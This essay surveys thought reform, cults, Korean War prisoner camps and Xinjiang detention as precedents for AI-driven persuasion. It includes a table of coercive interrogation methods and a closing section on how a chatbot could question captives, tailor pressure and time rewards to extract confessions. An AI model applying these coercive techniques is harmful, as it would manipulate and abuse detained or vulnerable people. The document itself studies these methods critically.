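# Thought reform, cults and totalitarian indoctrination as precedents for AI-driven value change

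## What thought reform, coercive persuasion and indoctrination are

Thought reform was the Chinese Communist program to remake people's beliefs through study, criticism and confession. Its first great wave ran from about 1948 to 1952. Western researchers interviewed people who had gone through it and made it the reference case for other deliberate attempts to change people's beliefs and values, in religious sects, abusive relationships, sales seminars, schools and online political movements. Psychiatrists, sociologists and lawyers have disputed ever since how well such attempts work. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because a chatbot can now talk with one person for months, and with millions of people at once. These older cases are the closest thing to a record of what it takes to change someone's values on purpose.

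### Where the words come from

The English word "brainwashing" dates from 1950, when the American journalist Edward Hunter used it to translate *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), a colloquialism he had heard from Chinese informants. The Chinese program's official name, *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, means something closer to "ideological remolding". Robert Jay Lifton (1961) translated it as "thought reform" in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. The Communist Party ran the program mainly within China, in universities, offices, prisons and peasant associations, on the theory that everyone brought up in the old society still carried its "ideological poisons". In a 1942 speech, Mao Zedong had compared exposing a man's errors to a surgeon removing an appendix to save the patient. Western publics heard mostly about a secondary use of these methods, the pressure that Chinese captors put on United Nations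 prisoners in the Korean War. The word spread so widely that American segregationists were soon accusing the Supreme Court of having fallen for "left-wing brainwashing".

Lifton, a psychiatrist who had served with the US Air Force in Japan and Korea, stopped in Hong Kong on his way home in January 1954 and stayed for seventeen months. He interviewed forty people. Twenty-five were Westerners, thirteen of them missionaries, most of whom had just come out of Chinese prisons. The other fifteen were Chinese intellectuals who had undergone thought reform in universities or in the "revolutionary colleges" that trained officials. He averaged fifteen to twenty hours with each Westerner and needed an interpreter for eleven of the Chinese. The interviews gave him detailed life histories but could not show how often the program worked. Every version he heard about combined confession of past wrongs with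 re-education in the Communist image. All of them used both force and moral appeal, with prisons relying more on force and the programs for the rest of the population more on exhortation.

Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at MIT who had studied returned prisoners of war, preferred the drier term "coercive persuasion", meaning the persuasion of people who cannot leave the situation. *Brainwashing*, his paper for a 1961 yearbook, describes the methods as effective but well known, and neither diabolical nor irresistible. It traces them to the 1930s and 1940s, when the Chinese Communist Party was too weak to rule by force alone. The Party's army relied on food from peasants, who could stop supplying it, and drew some of its recruits from captured soldiers, so the Party became skilled at winning over people who were neutral or hostile.

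Indoctrination, the loosest of these terms, means teaching a doctrine in a way that leaves the learner little room to question it. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary education, and Lifton watched a group of teachers at an American girls' college try. One said that the college was brainwashing its students. Another protested that the staff did not care what students believed, but had to take it back under questioning. A third suggested that teachers hold their beliefs "with a certain amount of tension", aware of the alternatives, and Lifton thought this teacher came closest to an answer. All education changes the learner, but it moves toward indoctrination when the student may not challenge the teacher or the doctrine.

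### Lifton's eight criteria of totalism

Lifton used "totalism" to mean an environment that claims authority over everything its members think, say and feel. He identified eight features of it from his interviews and offered them as a test to use when someone asks whether a group is "just like brainwashing".

- Milieu control: the group governs all communication, including, as far as it can, what a member says to himself. In prisons and revolutionary colleges people might not know who was informing on whom, but everyone knew that reports about them reached the authorities.
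- Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events and feelings so that these seem to arise by themselves, in the service of a higher purpose. Schein quotes the China scholar A. Doak Barnett on people who "enthusiastically" did things that plainly went against their own interests.
- The demand for purity: everything is either good or evil, and members must purge the evil in themselves without end. Cellmates took a prisoner's sprawling in his sleep as a sign of bourgeois selfishness.
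- The cult of confession: members must lay open their whole past and inner life, and own up even to things they have not done. Missionaries reached Hong Kong after making lurid confessions of espionage.
- Sacred science: the doctrine is beyond question and also claims scientific precision, so that a doubter is both immoral and irrational. Lifton imagined a university department whose head calls every rival approach "unscientific" and assigns rival authors only for ridicule.
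- Loading the language: stock phrases close a line of thought before it gets going. "Bourgeois mentality" disposed of any wish for individual expression or for a second view of a political question.
- Doctrine over person: where experience and doctrine conflict, experience gives way. Western prisoners had to recognize themselves as "evil imperialists", because the Party's version of Chinese history had that part for them to play.
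- The dispensing of existence: the group decides who has a right to exist. Some political criminals received a sentence of execution in two years' time, unless they showed progress in their reform before then.

Lifton warned against quickly matching environments to his list. No environment reaches complete totalism, many moderate ones show some of the eight features, and even in China the pressure came in waves. The list also describes an environment, not its effect on people, so a prison could meet all eight criteria and release people with their beliefs unchanged. Readers have sometimes confused the two. By the 1980s, Lifton wrote in a new preface, people who tried to pull recruits out of sects ("deprogrammers") were using the chapter in their work, while sect leaders were studying it to distance their own groups from the description.

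### Schein's stages

Schein described how the process unfolds in a single prisoner. In the stage he called unfreezing, pressure weakens whatever holds the person's present outlook in place. The prisoner is hungry and short of sleep, and no letters reach him. His cellmates, who are further along in their own reform, refuse to see him as a doctor or a missionary and accept only that he is a guilty criminal. In the changing stage, he finds a way to relieve this pressure. He comes to see that some of his cellmates sincerely want to reform, begins to judge his past by their standards, and finds he can confess to something without lying. An innocent letter about a trip through farm country now looks to him like economic intelligence for the enemy. The cellmates who had abused him become friendly, and his isolation ends.

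In refreezing, the last stage, the new outlook settles. Schein used the term in his book *Coercive Persuasion*, taking the metaphor from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. The yearbook paper describes the same process without the label. It reports that how long a change lasted depended on whether it fitted the prisoner's other values and whether people back home supported it.

On this account, hunger and fear give the prisoner a reason to look for new beliefs, but the beliefs come from the people around him. Schein therefore considered the group cell indispensable and treated interrogation mostly as one more source of stress.

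### Telling a changed mind from a cooperative one

Compliance means saying or doing what someone demands because of pressure, without believing it. Internalization means holding a belief or value as one's own, so that it lasts after the pressure ends. While the pressure lasts, an observer can hardly tell them apart. Visitors to China in the 1950s remarked on how alike everyone looked, spoke and acted. When Mao then invited criticism of the Party, in the Hundred Flowers campaign of 1956–57, people voiced so much that Lifton thought the Party was as surprised as anyone. Schein drew the same distinction for American soldiers captured in Korea, and found a good deal of collaboration but virtually no conversion.

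Many people fell somewhere between the two. Lifton's Chinese subjects moved among enthusiasm, compliance, withdrawal and resentment, and some went through all four. Compliance can also become sincere. A Western prisoner whom Lifton calls Miss Darrow found it safer to feel guilty than to fake guilt, since the people watching her would probably notice pretence.

A selection effect occurs when a program seems to change people only because those who entered or stayed were already inclined to change. Suppose a thousand people attend a sect's introductory weekend and fifty are members a year later. All fifty may say they were transformed. But if those fifty had already been looking for roughly that kind of community, the weekend may only have separated them from the rest.

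Schein believed that even in captivity, Western prisoners changed their attitudes in earnest only if they were already predisposed to. Those who had seen the orderly Communist takeover of Peking were readier to believe the promises of leniency than those who had seen the violence of land reform. Lifton's Chinese sample was skewed toward people who rejected thought reform. They had left the mainland, often because thought reform had repelled them, so he could not study contented converts.

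Evidence that a program works would therefore have to show that the new belief or value survives release, when the program can no longer reward or punish it, and that it is more common among people who went through the program than among similar people who did not. If 20 percent of a program's graduates hold the belief two years later, and 15 percent of a comparable group hold it too, the program accounts for the belief in about five of every hundred graduates. Neither Lifton's interviews nor Schein's could meet this standard, because nobody assigned prisoners to thought reform randomly. Release also brings its own pressures. An American who came home in 1955 professing sympathy for Communism could expect hostility, so a belief that faded after his return may have been real until that hostility changed his mind.

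### The dispute over "brainwashing"

In the 1970s the debate about thought reform shifted from Chinese prisons to new religious movements, most of which did not physically confine their members. Many writers call these movements cults. "High-control group" is a more neutral term for any group that regulates its members' contacts, time, information and private life.

Margaret Singer, a psychologist who had worked with Schein on tests of prisoners returned from Korea, argued that some cults practised thought reform without imprisoning their members. She and the sociologist Janja Lalich made the case to a general audience in *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), for which Lifton wrote the foreword. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers, shifted the question from why people join to what keeps them from leaving. He also proposed telling obedience from agreement by watching a group whose doctrine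 is changing fast. If members really agree with their leader, they will sometimes change their minds before he does, but if they obey uncritically, he will always move first and they will follow at once. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), Zablocki complained that the word "brainwashing" had become too emotionally charged for scholars to discuss its merits calmly.

Sceptics of brainwashing theory began with recruitment and membership numbers. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist who studied the Unification Church (the "Moonies") for nearly seven years, found that many people attended its recruitment meetings without joining, and that many who joined later left voluntarily. James Richardson, an American sociologist, argued that if such groups had a powerful conversion technique, they should have grown fast, but most had not. Massimo Introvigne, who runs CESNUR, an Italian center for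 the study of new religions, goes further and likens the theory to flat-earth cosmology in *Global Anti-Cultism and the Return of "Brainwashing" Theories* (2026). He writes as an advocate, and Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) reports that he issued a manifesto with other scholars and religious-freedom activists.

Barker's and Richardson's points rule out an irresistible technique, but Lifton and Schein had never believed in one. Life in such a group may still change some of the people who stay more than they would have changed anyway. Zablocki thought there was too much testimony from former members to explain away, but that testimony cannot establish this weaker claim without a comparison group. Some of the dispute is also about what "brainwashing" means. In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (2020),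 Lindquist and Kent found the two camps unclear on whether the word meant a psychological condition or a social program. (Stephen Kent had taken part in one of the exchanges they examined.) The distinction matters because a program can exist and mostly fail to produce the condition.

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of US psychologists, appointed Singer to chair a task force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control (DIMPAC). In May 1987 one of the APA's boards rejected the task force's final report because it lacked "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" (American Psychological Association, 1987). Jeffrey Fisher, an outside reviewer, wrote that the field had no good, hard data, only weak studies and anecdotes with problems such as self-selection. Another reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, thought that "brainwashing"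 explained nothing and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about techniques of persuasion and control. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

Later accounts have overstated the APA board's decision. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a CESNUR text stating that the APA found the theories themselves lacking in scientific rigor, but the board used those words about the task force's report. The decision counts against the case Singer's group made in 1987, and it does not settle whether the theories are sound.

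US courts grew wary of expert testimony on brainwashing after 1990, and the concept faded for a while before returning in the 2020s. Introvigne (2022), in *Brainwashing*, links its return to the events of January 6, 2021, after which some people called Donald Trump's followers brainwashed and others said the same of Americans who accepted the election result. His 2026 paper names three other ways it returned: laws against coercive control (a pattern of isolation, monitoring, rules and threats by which one partner dominates another), the idea of "spiritual abuse", and trafficking prosecutions that rest on psychological coercion. He considers this pseudoscience under new names. He grants that coercive control may be a legitimate concept inside a marriage, where emotional dependency, shared money and intimacy combine, but denies that membership in a religious organization combines them. That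 denial looks weak for communal groups whose members live together and pool their property, and a good part of the present dispute depends on it.

Rebecca Lemov, a historian of science at Harvard, applies the concept to technology. She coined "hyper-persuasion", a term in the subtitle of her 2025 book *The Instability of Truth*, for the highly targeted techniques that modern media make possible. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Brainwashing?*, she compared the successive shocks of a news feed to the disorientation with which thought reform begins, and drew a parallel between milieu control and the narrowing of what a user sees. She worried that AI companions may work from psychological profiles built from data that people give away online. Lemov offered no measurements of changed beliefs to support these parallels. A user can also put the phone down, although she would answer that many cannot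 seem to. Her comparison raises the question of which parts of the old methods required imprisonment.

### Four questions for every technique

How much an older technique matters as a precedent for AI depends on the answers to four questions.

- Can software do it? Lifton contrasted the telescreen in George Orwell's *1984*, a machine that watches people, with the Chinese system, in which other people did the watching and reporting. He thought that the human version reached deeper. Machines that hold a conversation reopen the comparison.
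- Does fitting it to the person help? Members of Chinese study groups wrote their life stories and then had to work out how the doctrine applied to them. Whether this tailoring achieved anything beyond what the pressure of the group did anyway is a separate thing to measure.
- Can it reach many people cheaply? Schein cites a Chinese claim that special campaigns could mobilize 15 percent of the population to propagandize the other 85, which comes to fewer than six listeners for each persuader.
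- Does it fail without power over the body? A technique that works only on people whom someone can starve, keep awake or lock in is beyond a chatbot, unless somebody else supplies the force.

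## Captivity, exhaustion and fear

A captor decides when a prisoner eats, when he sleeps and whether he hears a friendly voice. The Korean War of 1950–53 left the fullest record of how this power affects people's minds, because both sides ran large camps and the US military questioned its returning prisoners at length. Many of them had signed or said things for the enemy, but very few had come to believe those things.

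### What control of the body does

The social scientist Albert Biderman based *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) on the US Air Force's interviews with its returned airmen. About half of the 235 airmen whom the Chinese sent home had faced attempts to extort a false confession. Biderman sorted their captors' actions into eight methods.

| Method | What the captor does | Effect on the prisoner |
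|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps him alone, or cuts off a small group | Loses the support of others and comes to depend on the interrogator |
| Monopolization of perception | Bare cell, darkness or glare, monotonous food | Thinks of little except his predicament |
| Induced exhaustion | Hunger, cold, lack of sleep, endless questioning | Has less strength, mental and physical, to resist |
| Threats | Hints at death, at never going home, at harm to family | Anxiety and despair |
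| Occasional indulgences | Favors, promises, sudden changes of mood | Has a reason to comply and cannot get used to deprivation |
| Showing omnipotence | Takes cooperation for granted, claims to know everything | Sees resistance as futile |
| Degradation | Filth, insults, no privacy | Finds that resisting hurts his self-respect more than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Enforces petty rules, makes him write | Gets into the habit of obeying |

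Biderman left torture off the list on purpose. Attempts to beat a confession out of a prisoner were especially likely to fail completely, although the fear of violence did help interrogators. The most effective way they inflicted pain was to make a prisoner stand or sit at attention, in one extreme case day and night for a week with only brief breaks. A prisoner made to stand struggles against his own body rather than against a torturer, whom prisoners often outlast. As long as he stays standing, he also assumes the interrogator could do something worse, though in Korea the interrogator often lacked that power. When he goes home, he can truthfully report that nobody hit him.

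Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, tried to explain how captors' treatment of prisoners produces cooperation. The two psychologists and one psychiatrist had belonged to an Air Force study group on survival training. Debility, in their account, comes from hunger, fatigue and disease. It narrows the prisoner's thinking, and he loses the long view of his life that normally helps him recognize what he would never do. Dependency follows because only the captor can end the misery, and short, unpredictable respites remind the prisoner of this. After long isolation, he may welcome even a hostile interrogation for the company. Dread covers everything he fears, including that he will never satisfy his interrogators.

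Captivity, exhaustion and fear do not produce a confession by themselves. The captor gets one by easing the misery when the prisoner says something useful, so the prisoner learns which kinds of talk bring food or sleep. The prisoner needs little training for this, because people have used speech to get relief since infancy. Irregular relief works better than regular relief because it keeps him hoping, and because, in laboratory experiments, behavior that was rewarded unpredictably persists longest after the rewards stop. If the captor never lets up, the prisoner becomes apathetic, which Farber and colleagues counted as a failure for the captor. They also thought a prisoner in an extreme state of debility, dependency and dread probably could not hold out forever, if he lived.

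The theory fits what the airmen described, but Farber and colleagues extrapolated it from experiments on learning and did not test it on prisoners. They also did not think the Chinese were applying it knowingly, and pointed out that animal trainers can be very good at shaping behavior without being psychologists.

### The camps in Korea

According to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War, in *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), 7,190 Americans were captured in the Korean War, 6,656 of them Army troops. Most were captured in the first winter. North Korean guards shot some of the men who dropped out on the marches north, and on one march 500 of 700 prisoners died. According to Schein, more than 40 percent of the prisoners died within six months of capture, mainly from hunger, cold and untreated wounds and illness. He could not tell whether the Chinese were unable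 or unwilling to supply the camps, but they gave extra food and medicine to men who cooperated.

The Chinese often greeted a captured soldier with an outstretched hand and the word "Congratulations". Under their "lenient policy", they treated him as a misguided person who could still learn the truth about the war if he studied and showed his sincerity by helping them. In the spring of 1951 they moved the prisoners to permanent camps along the Yalu River, where food and shelter were much better but the pressure continued. They separated officers, and later sergeants, from the other men and put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of the squads. They banned religious services and any other gathering they had not organized. They recruited informers, then let prisoners know that the authorities had learned of their private conversations. They also withheld mail unless it was harmless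 or brought bad news, and told men who asked about their letters that none had come.

Each day, prisoners attended a compulsory lecture followed by a monitored discussion. Schein thought the lectures crude; one speaker told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. Essay contests offered food as a prize, and the most pro-Communist entry always won. Cooperative prisoners, known as "progressives", wore a peace dove on the lapel and could move about freely, while persistent resisters did hard labor in separate compounds. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein concluded that the much-feared brainwashing had really been intensive indoctrination.

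Most prisoners withdrew into themselves. They cooperated enough to survive and tried to give the propagandists nothing useful. Some needed months at home before they felt comfortable being close to anyone.

How many prisoners collaborated depends on what counts as collaboration. Schein gives a range of 10 to 70 percent for those who committed at least one such act, but he considered the statistics close to meaningless because the men themselves often could not judge what would look disloyal. *Brainwashing in Korea*, a newspaper report, describes an Air Force surgeon telling a North Carolina civic club in 1957 that about 70 percent of the captured soldiers had become traitors. The Defense Advisory Committee found that at most 192 of the 4,428 survivors, about 4 percent, could face charges of serious offenses against comrades or country.

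In 1956, Julius Segal's Army research team made the most detailed breakdown of returned prisoners' conduct, which Wolters (1971) summarized in *The Code of Conduct*, a thesis on the rules for captured American soldiers. The team studied all 3,323 Army returnees and classed 15 percent as "participators", for whom the Army had recommended court-martial or dishonorable discharge. Another 5 percent were "resisters", who had been recommended for a decoration or had resisted on at least two distinct occasions. The remaining 80 percent were "middle men", with little or contradictory evidence against them.

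The team then compared 579 of these men closely. Resisters and participators did not differ in age, schooling, rank or religion, but promises of reward had influenced 92 percent of the participators and only 10 percent of the resisters. More than three quarters of the participators had met with little or no threat or abuse. The captors punished men for resisting and rewarded them for cooperating, so the treatment was partly a result of the behavior, and these figures don't prove that rewards worked better than abuse. The comparison also leaves out everyone who died.

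### Refusing to go home

Refusing to go home seems to be better evidence of a prisoner's conversion than signing a petition. After the Korean armistice in 1953, 23 American prisoners did not want to go home. The Communist side handed them over to a commission of neutral nations, and 21 of them stayed with the Communists. Those 21 were fewer than one in two hundred of the American prisoners who survived, and Farber and colleagues doubted that all of them had truly converted.

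The numbers were very different in the camps of the United Nations Command, led by the United States, which held about 21,000 Chinese prisoners. In *To Return Home or "Return to Taiwan"*, the historian Cheng David Chang (2011) found that 6,670 of them went home in the exchanges of 1953, while 14,235 went to Taiwan, the seat of the Nationalist government that had lost the Chinese civil war. Taiwan's foreign minister presented this to the United Nations as the Chinese people's verdict on Communism. Taiwan Today has also published the claim that the prisoners' anti-Communism was spontaneous, on the grounds that the UN forces had attempted no political indoctrination.

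Chang's account, based on archives and interviews with former prisoners, is much less flattering. The prisoners brought the loyalties and grudges of the civil war with them. A core of committed anti-Communists gained control of many of the compounds, and Nationalist interpreters and teachers on the American payroll kept these men in touch with Taiwan. In April 1952 the UN Command asked each prisoner to choose whether to go home, and announced that the choice was final. Indian troops acting for the commission of neutral nations later took custody of the men who had refused. The commission's Indian chairman, General Thimayya, was shocked on the first day, when prisoners tried to kill two others who were attempting to escape and ask for repatriation. Communist officials were allowed 90 days to talk to the prisoners, but interviews took place on only ten days and reached about 15 percent of the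 Chinese. Of those, 136 chose to go home. Another 304 got home by escaping or breaking ranks.

Compounds under pro-Communist control were no less violent. Their leaders approved the killing of 17 suspected traitors. The day before the armistice, they ordered the death of an interpreter whose parents had moved to Taiwan, but he survived because the armistice was signed.

Chang concludes that most prisoners followed their compound's leaders, out of regional ties, secret-society brotherhood, calculation, or fear of those leaders or of punishment at home. The leaders had generally held their convictions before capture. The elaborate Chinese program kept 21 Americans, while a camp system that claimed to do no indoctrination sent more than 14,000 Chinese to the other side. Counts like these are poor evidence of how well anyone persuaded the prisoners, because they depend heavily on who controls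 the compound and what prisoners expect to find at home.

### Why force yields statements more readily than beliefs

The mechanism that Farber and colleagues described acts only on what the prisoner does and says. A captor can reward a signature but cannot see whether the prisoner believes what he signed, so an insincere prisoner gets the same meal as a sincere one.

Their account also explains why so little lasted. They argued that loyalty and courage are habits of responding to particular surroundings, which the camp had removed. Back among family and friends, the returned soldier met the old cues and felt much as he had before. The few lasting changes of outlook that Schein found were among Western civilians, mostly people held in the Peking prison, which had group cells.

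Even getting the statement was hard when the captors wanted it to look sincere. Biderman distinguished between making a prisoner compliant and teaching him what compliance should look like. The ideal confessor described crimes he had never committed in meticulous detail, placed them in a wider political conspiracy, and thanked his patient captors for his change of heart. But interrogators seldom told a prisoner what they wanted, so he had to guess, and build the story from his imagination and irrelevant events in his own life. One man went through this for two years. Some prisoners who seemed to be resisting had simply not worked out what the interrogator wanted.

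None of the few airmen who underwent the full treatment became the repentant criminal their captors wanted. The North Koreans, who cared less about repentance, extorted false confessions faster.

The committee counted 78 men whom the Communist side had put under duress over its accusation that the United States had waged germ warfare. Thirty-eight signed confessions and forty did not. Biderman distrusted such tallies and drew up a scale from complete resistance to complete compliance, with steps in between for actions such as retracting a confession or writing one too contradictory to be believed. Whenever interrogators kept up the pressure, their prisoners ended somewhere in the middle. He wrote that one could truthfully report that all of them had resisted or that all had complied, depending on where one drew the line.

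Interrogators in Korea demanded detail and made each prisoner fit his story to those of others in the same position. People usually trust a detailed confession, and trust it more when another suspect's statement agrees with it. But a confession made in custody is useful as evidence only if it contains checkable facts that the interrogators did not know.

The same pattern appeared in Vietnam. Wolters describes how captors in Hanoi made Robert Frishman, a US Navy lieutenant, crouch on a stool for up to three days at a time to get him to write about his "criminal acts". He gave them statements, though never exactly the ones they had asked for, and he denounced the treatment after his release.

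### The camps in Xinjiang

Since 2017 the Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim people in the northwestern region of Xinjiang, in what it calls vocational education and training centers. It has published no full count, but outside estimates are commonly a million or more.

A 2017 directive from Xinjiang's security authorities, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, tells staff at the detention centers to cover dormitories and classrooms with cameras, leaving no blind spots. It also tells them to teach Mandarin, promote "repentance and confession", and score detainees on their ideological transformation, study and discipline. Former detainees have described constant hunger, beatings and long hours strapped into metal chairs. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found such accounts credible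 and concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects these findings, describes the centers as a program against extremism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated.

Police use software to help select people for the camps. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, phones and home visits, and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app that feeds data into it and reported in 2019 that unusual electricity use or avoiding the front door could attract attention. The government also sends officials to stay with families, and they add what they see in the home. According to a leaked bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them for "education and training".

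Almost nothing is known about whether the camps change what people believe. No independent researcher has been able to compare former detainees with similar people who were never detained. The UN office interviewed forty people, 26 of whom had been held or had worked in the facilities. Those who reach safety abroad and testify are probably among the least converted, much like the refugees Lifton met in Hong Kong, and people still in Xinjiang cannot speak freely to an interviewer. The camps' own scores measure conduct and recitation, and a frightened person can comply with both without believing what they recite. Officials also cite the absence of terrorist attacks since the campaign began, but mass detention and surveillance could prevent attacks without changing anyone's beliefs.

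The Korean evidence suggests much compliance and little conversion among detained Uyghurs. It may not fully apply, because the Americans recovered their old attitudes in surroundings that supported them, while released Uyghurs return to a region where the state also polices prayer, language and family life. The recovery that Farber and colleagues expected after release may therefore be slower there, or may not happen.

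### What software could do for a captor

Software can already watch and score captives, and current chatbots could question them. Biderman presumed that the Chinese had too few trained interrogators to give most airmen the full treatment, and he noted that the interrogators' success tripled with experience. A chatbot would ease that shortage because it could question any number of prisoners through the night, remember every answer, and compare each story with the others. It could also recommend when to grant a favor.

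Tailoring questions to the person would probably help as well. Interrogators in Korea searched prisoners' autobiographies for discrepancies to use as leverage, and traced each man's misfortunes to the political system he had grown up under. Nobody measured how much this added to the effects of hunger and fear. A machine with access to someone's messages and records could do this tailoring more thoroughly and teach him faster what he was supposed to say. The most likely result is more false confessions, and more convincing ones, but the Korean studies give no reason to expect more converts.

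Using the technique on many people remains expensive because each of them needs a cell, food and guards, although automated monitoring reduces the number of guards. The technique fails without captivity. Unpredictable rewards also work outside prisons, but they were so strong in the camps because the reward was sleep or a meal. An AI system becomes dangerous in this way when a police force, an army or a kidnapper is already holding the person it talks to.

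## Confession and criticism in small groups

Hunger and lack of sleep made prisoners in Korea cooperate, but most of the few Westerners who came home with a changed outlook had lived in the group cells of the Peking prison. The Party also ran similar groups outside prison. Schein describes study groups of ten to twelve people in every village, school, factory and farm, and the army and the new "revolutionary universities" had their own. Comparing the prison groups with the others gives a rough idea of how much a group's effect on people's beliefs depends on the brute force behind it.

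### What a study group did

A new group member began by writing his life story in detail, and people who could not write dictated theirs to a scribe. The group then searched it for the origins of his "reactionary" views. He could hardly dispute the facts his critics used, because he had supplied them. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi (1959), in *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation*, drew on interviews with Chinese soldiers whom the UN side had captured in Korea. Some had earlier fought for the Nationalists and gone through intensive reform. They had to rewrite their autobiographies repeatedly, and wanting to be finished gave them a reason to see their lives as the Party did.

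In the study sessions that came next, members were expected to raise doubts about the official view after a lecture or reading, and everyone else had to argue for it until all agreed. Someone who keeps a doubt to himself can suppose that others share it, but once he says it aloud, he hears ten people reject it, and they get practice in defending the doctrine. The cadres (lower Party officials) who led the discussions also mixed politics with ordinary morality. They taught that a good Communist was unselfish, and that unselfishness included paying ever higher taxes. Few people would argue against unselfishness, and nobody could claim to have lived up to it, so everyone had something to confess.

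In the army, most soldiers had a criticism meeting every day. Each man criticized his own thoughts, moods and remarks, and then those of his comrades. One soldier told his interviewers he had felt it was "better to be killed in battle than to be criticized". The men learned that accusing themselves hurt less than a joint attack by everyone else, and that anyone who spared a comrade would be questioned about their connection. If a member held out, the others might denounce him together to his face, which the Party called "struggle". Villages held accusation meetings against landlords, at which activists timed their charges to build up anger. Some of these meetings led directly to an execution.

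Members also had to confess repeatedly. Lifton describes a man he calls Hu Wei-han, who spent six months at a revolutionary university outside Peking. Hu's group of ten students wrote a "thought summary" at the end of each course and read it aloud for the others to criticize. Groups challenged one another to produce fuller confessions. The final summary took ten days to write, ran to between 5,000 and 25,000 characters, and began two generations before the student's birth. Every member had to sign every other member's summary and so shared the blame if it proved inadequate. The document then followed the student through his career. Repetition affected how people thought, even if they doubted what they were writing. Years later Hu could not tell which ideas in his summary he had believed, and he said that after using the Party's phrases for so long "you feel chained".

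The last step was to denounce one's past in public, which for a young intellectual usually meant denouncing his father. A cadre told Hu that this was the most important part of his reform. The denunciation turned the student against the people most likely to support his old views, and committed him to a public position that was hard to abandon. While the cadre was pressing him, Hu learned that the Communists had imprisoned his father, who had followed Hu's advice to cooperate with them. Hu got around the demand by writing that his father's kindness to peasants had been especially reactionary, because it made the landlords' position more secure.

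Such a denunciation could damage loyalty even if nobody believed it. One former Nationalist officer wrote to his old squad urging them to accept the Communist program. He was sure they knew he had been forced to write the letter, but he felt it had destroyed the loyalty between them.

### Why unanimous groups are hard to resist

Schein explained the power of the group using experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in the 1950s. Asch seated a student among several others and asked them all to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The answer was obvious, but the others were working for Asch, and in most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, and about three quarters did so at least once. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake.

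Schein's claim that the unanimity of several others is "virtually impossible to resist psychologically" is stronger than Asch's results support. Asch's participants gave the right answer most of the time, and about a quarter of them never yielded. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about one time in twenty. They also yielded much less when they could write their answers privately, so a good deal of what Asch saw was outward compliance.

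The study group removed both of these escapes. Its members had to answer every doubt with the official view, so a doubter found no ally, and nobody could answer in private. At Hu's university, the authorities moved committed activists between groups so that each group always had one or two.

The soldiers could not find allies outside the meetings either. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi point out that a man who suspected his comrades of only pretending to disapprove of him had no way to check. Everyone's safety depended on joining in, so the group would have looked the same whether all its members believed or none did. One soldier tested recruits by looking for one who was sometimes lazy and remarking to him that the work was hard. If the recruit agreed, the two could risk talking for a few minutes.

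Asch's students spent less than an hour judging the lengths of lines among strangers who had no power over them. His experiments therefore explain why people in study groups spoke alike, but they are weak evidence that the groups changed anyone's values.

### The Peking prison: a group with force behind it

In the Peking prison, cellmates worked on a prisoner day and night. If he was manacled, he needed their help to eat and relieve himself. According to Schein, having several cellmates mattered for reasons besides unanimity, because at least one was likely to see through any excuse the prisoner tried, and at least one was likely to resemble him enough in background or temperament for him to identify with. The cellmates then coached him and told him at once whether he was on the right track. Formal study and criticism sessions had little effect on a Western prisoner until he had begun to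 see himself through his cellmates' eyes.

Schein guessed that no more than about fifty Americans and Europeans went through the full regime. Many of the rest were held in solitary confinement or with other unreformed prisoners they were forbidden to speak to, or went through study and criticism as a daily ritual. Conversions were rare, and Schein thought that even a prisoner already inclined to change needed a highly effective group cell to convert.

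In the prison camps in Korea, the group itself was unconvinced. The Chinese could not get American soldiers to criticize one another without the exercise turning into mockery. Instead they would accuse a man of something like spitting in a forbidden place and make him confess in front of his company. He usually worked in enough slang to ridicule the procedure, and the men listening were on his side, but watching him humiliate himself still hurt their morale.

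The comparison suggests that a group of sincere believers made the difference, but it can't prove this, because the Peking prison also had more skilled and motivated staff, and its prisoners had seen a better side of the new government than prisoners elsewhere. The change also didn't always last among the Americans who arrived in Hong Kong under Communist influence. Several later wondered how they could have believed what they had professed, and several others wavered between the two sides. Some remained convinced of their guilt and were prepared to face hostility at home for saying so.

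*Preliminary Report on Chinese Communist Indoctrination of Military Prisoners of War* (Lewis, 1963) adds a reason why foreigners were a poor test. A foreign prisoner's reward for reforming was to leave China, while a Chinese person's reward was a place in the new society, where the teaching would continue. The Party expected much more of its own citizens and expected most of the effect on foreigners to wear off once they were home.

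### Universities and the army: the threat in the background

Reform at Hu's university began with almost no pressure. For two weeks the students ate, talked and made friends, and Hu felt he was starting a new life. The students had told their new friends about their pasts, and now they had to use what they had heard to reform one another. Nobody beat them, but cadres hinted that a stubborn student might face a mass meeting, and rumors spread that the Party would send "reactionaries" to prison labor. Hu saw one student denounced before about 3,000 others.

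Hu secretly became more hostile as he conformed, and dreaded talking in his sleep. He estimated that up to a third of the students had visible symptoms of strain, such as insomnia or stomach trouble. When he went to the school doctor with fatigue, the doctor told him that his thoughts must be sick. One student killed himself and two went to mental hospitals. But many of the students in their teens and early twenties seemed to take part in reform with real joy, and most of the students seemed relieved when it was over. Hu left for Hong Kong in 1950.

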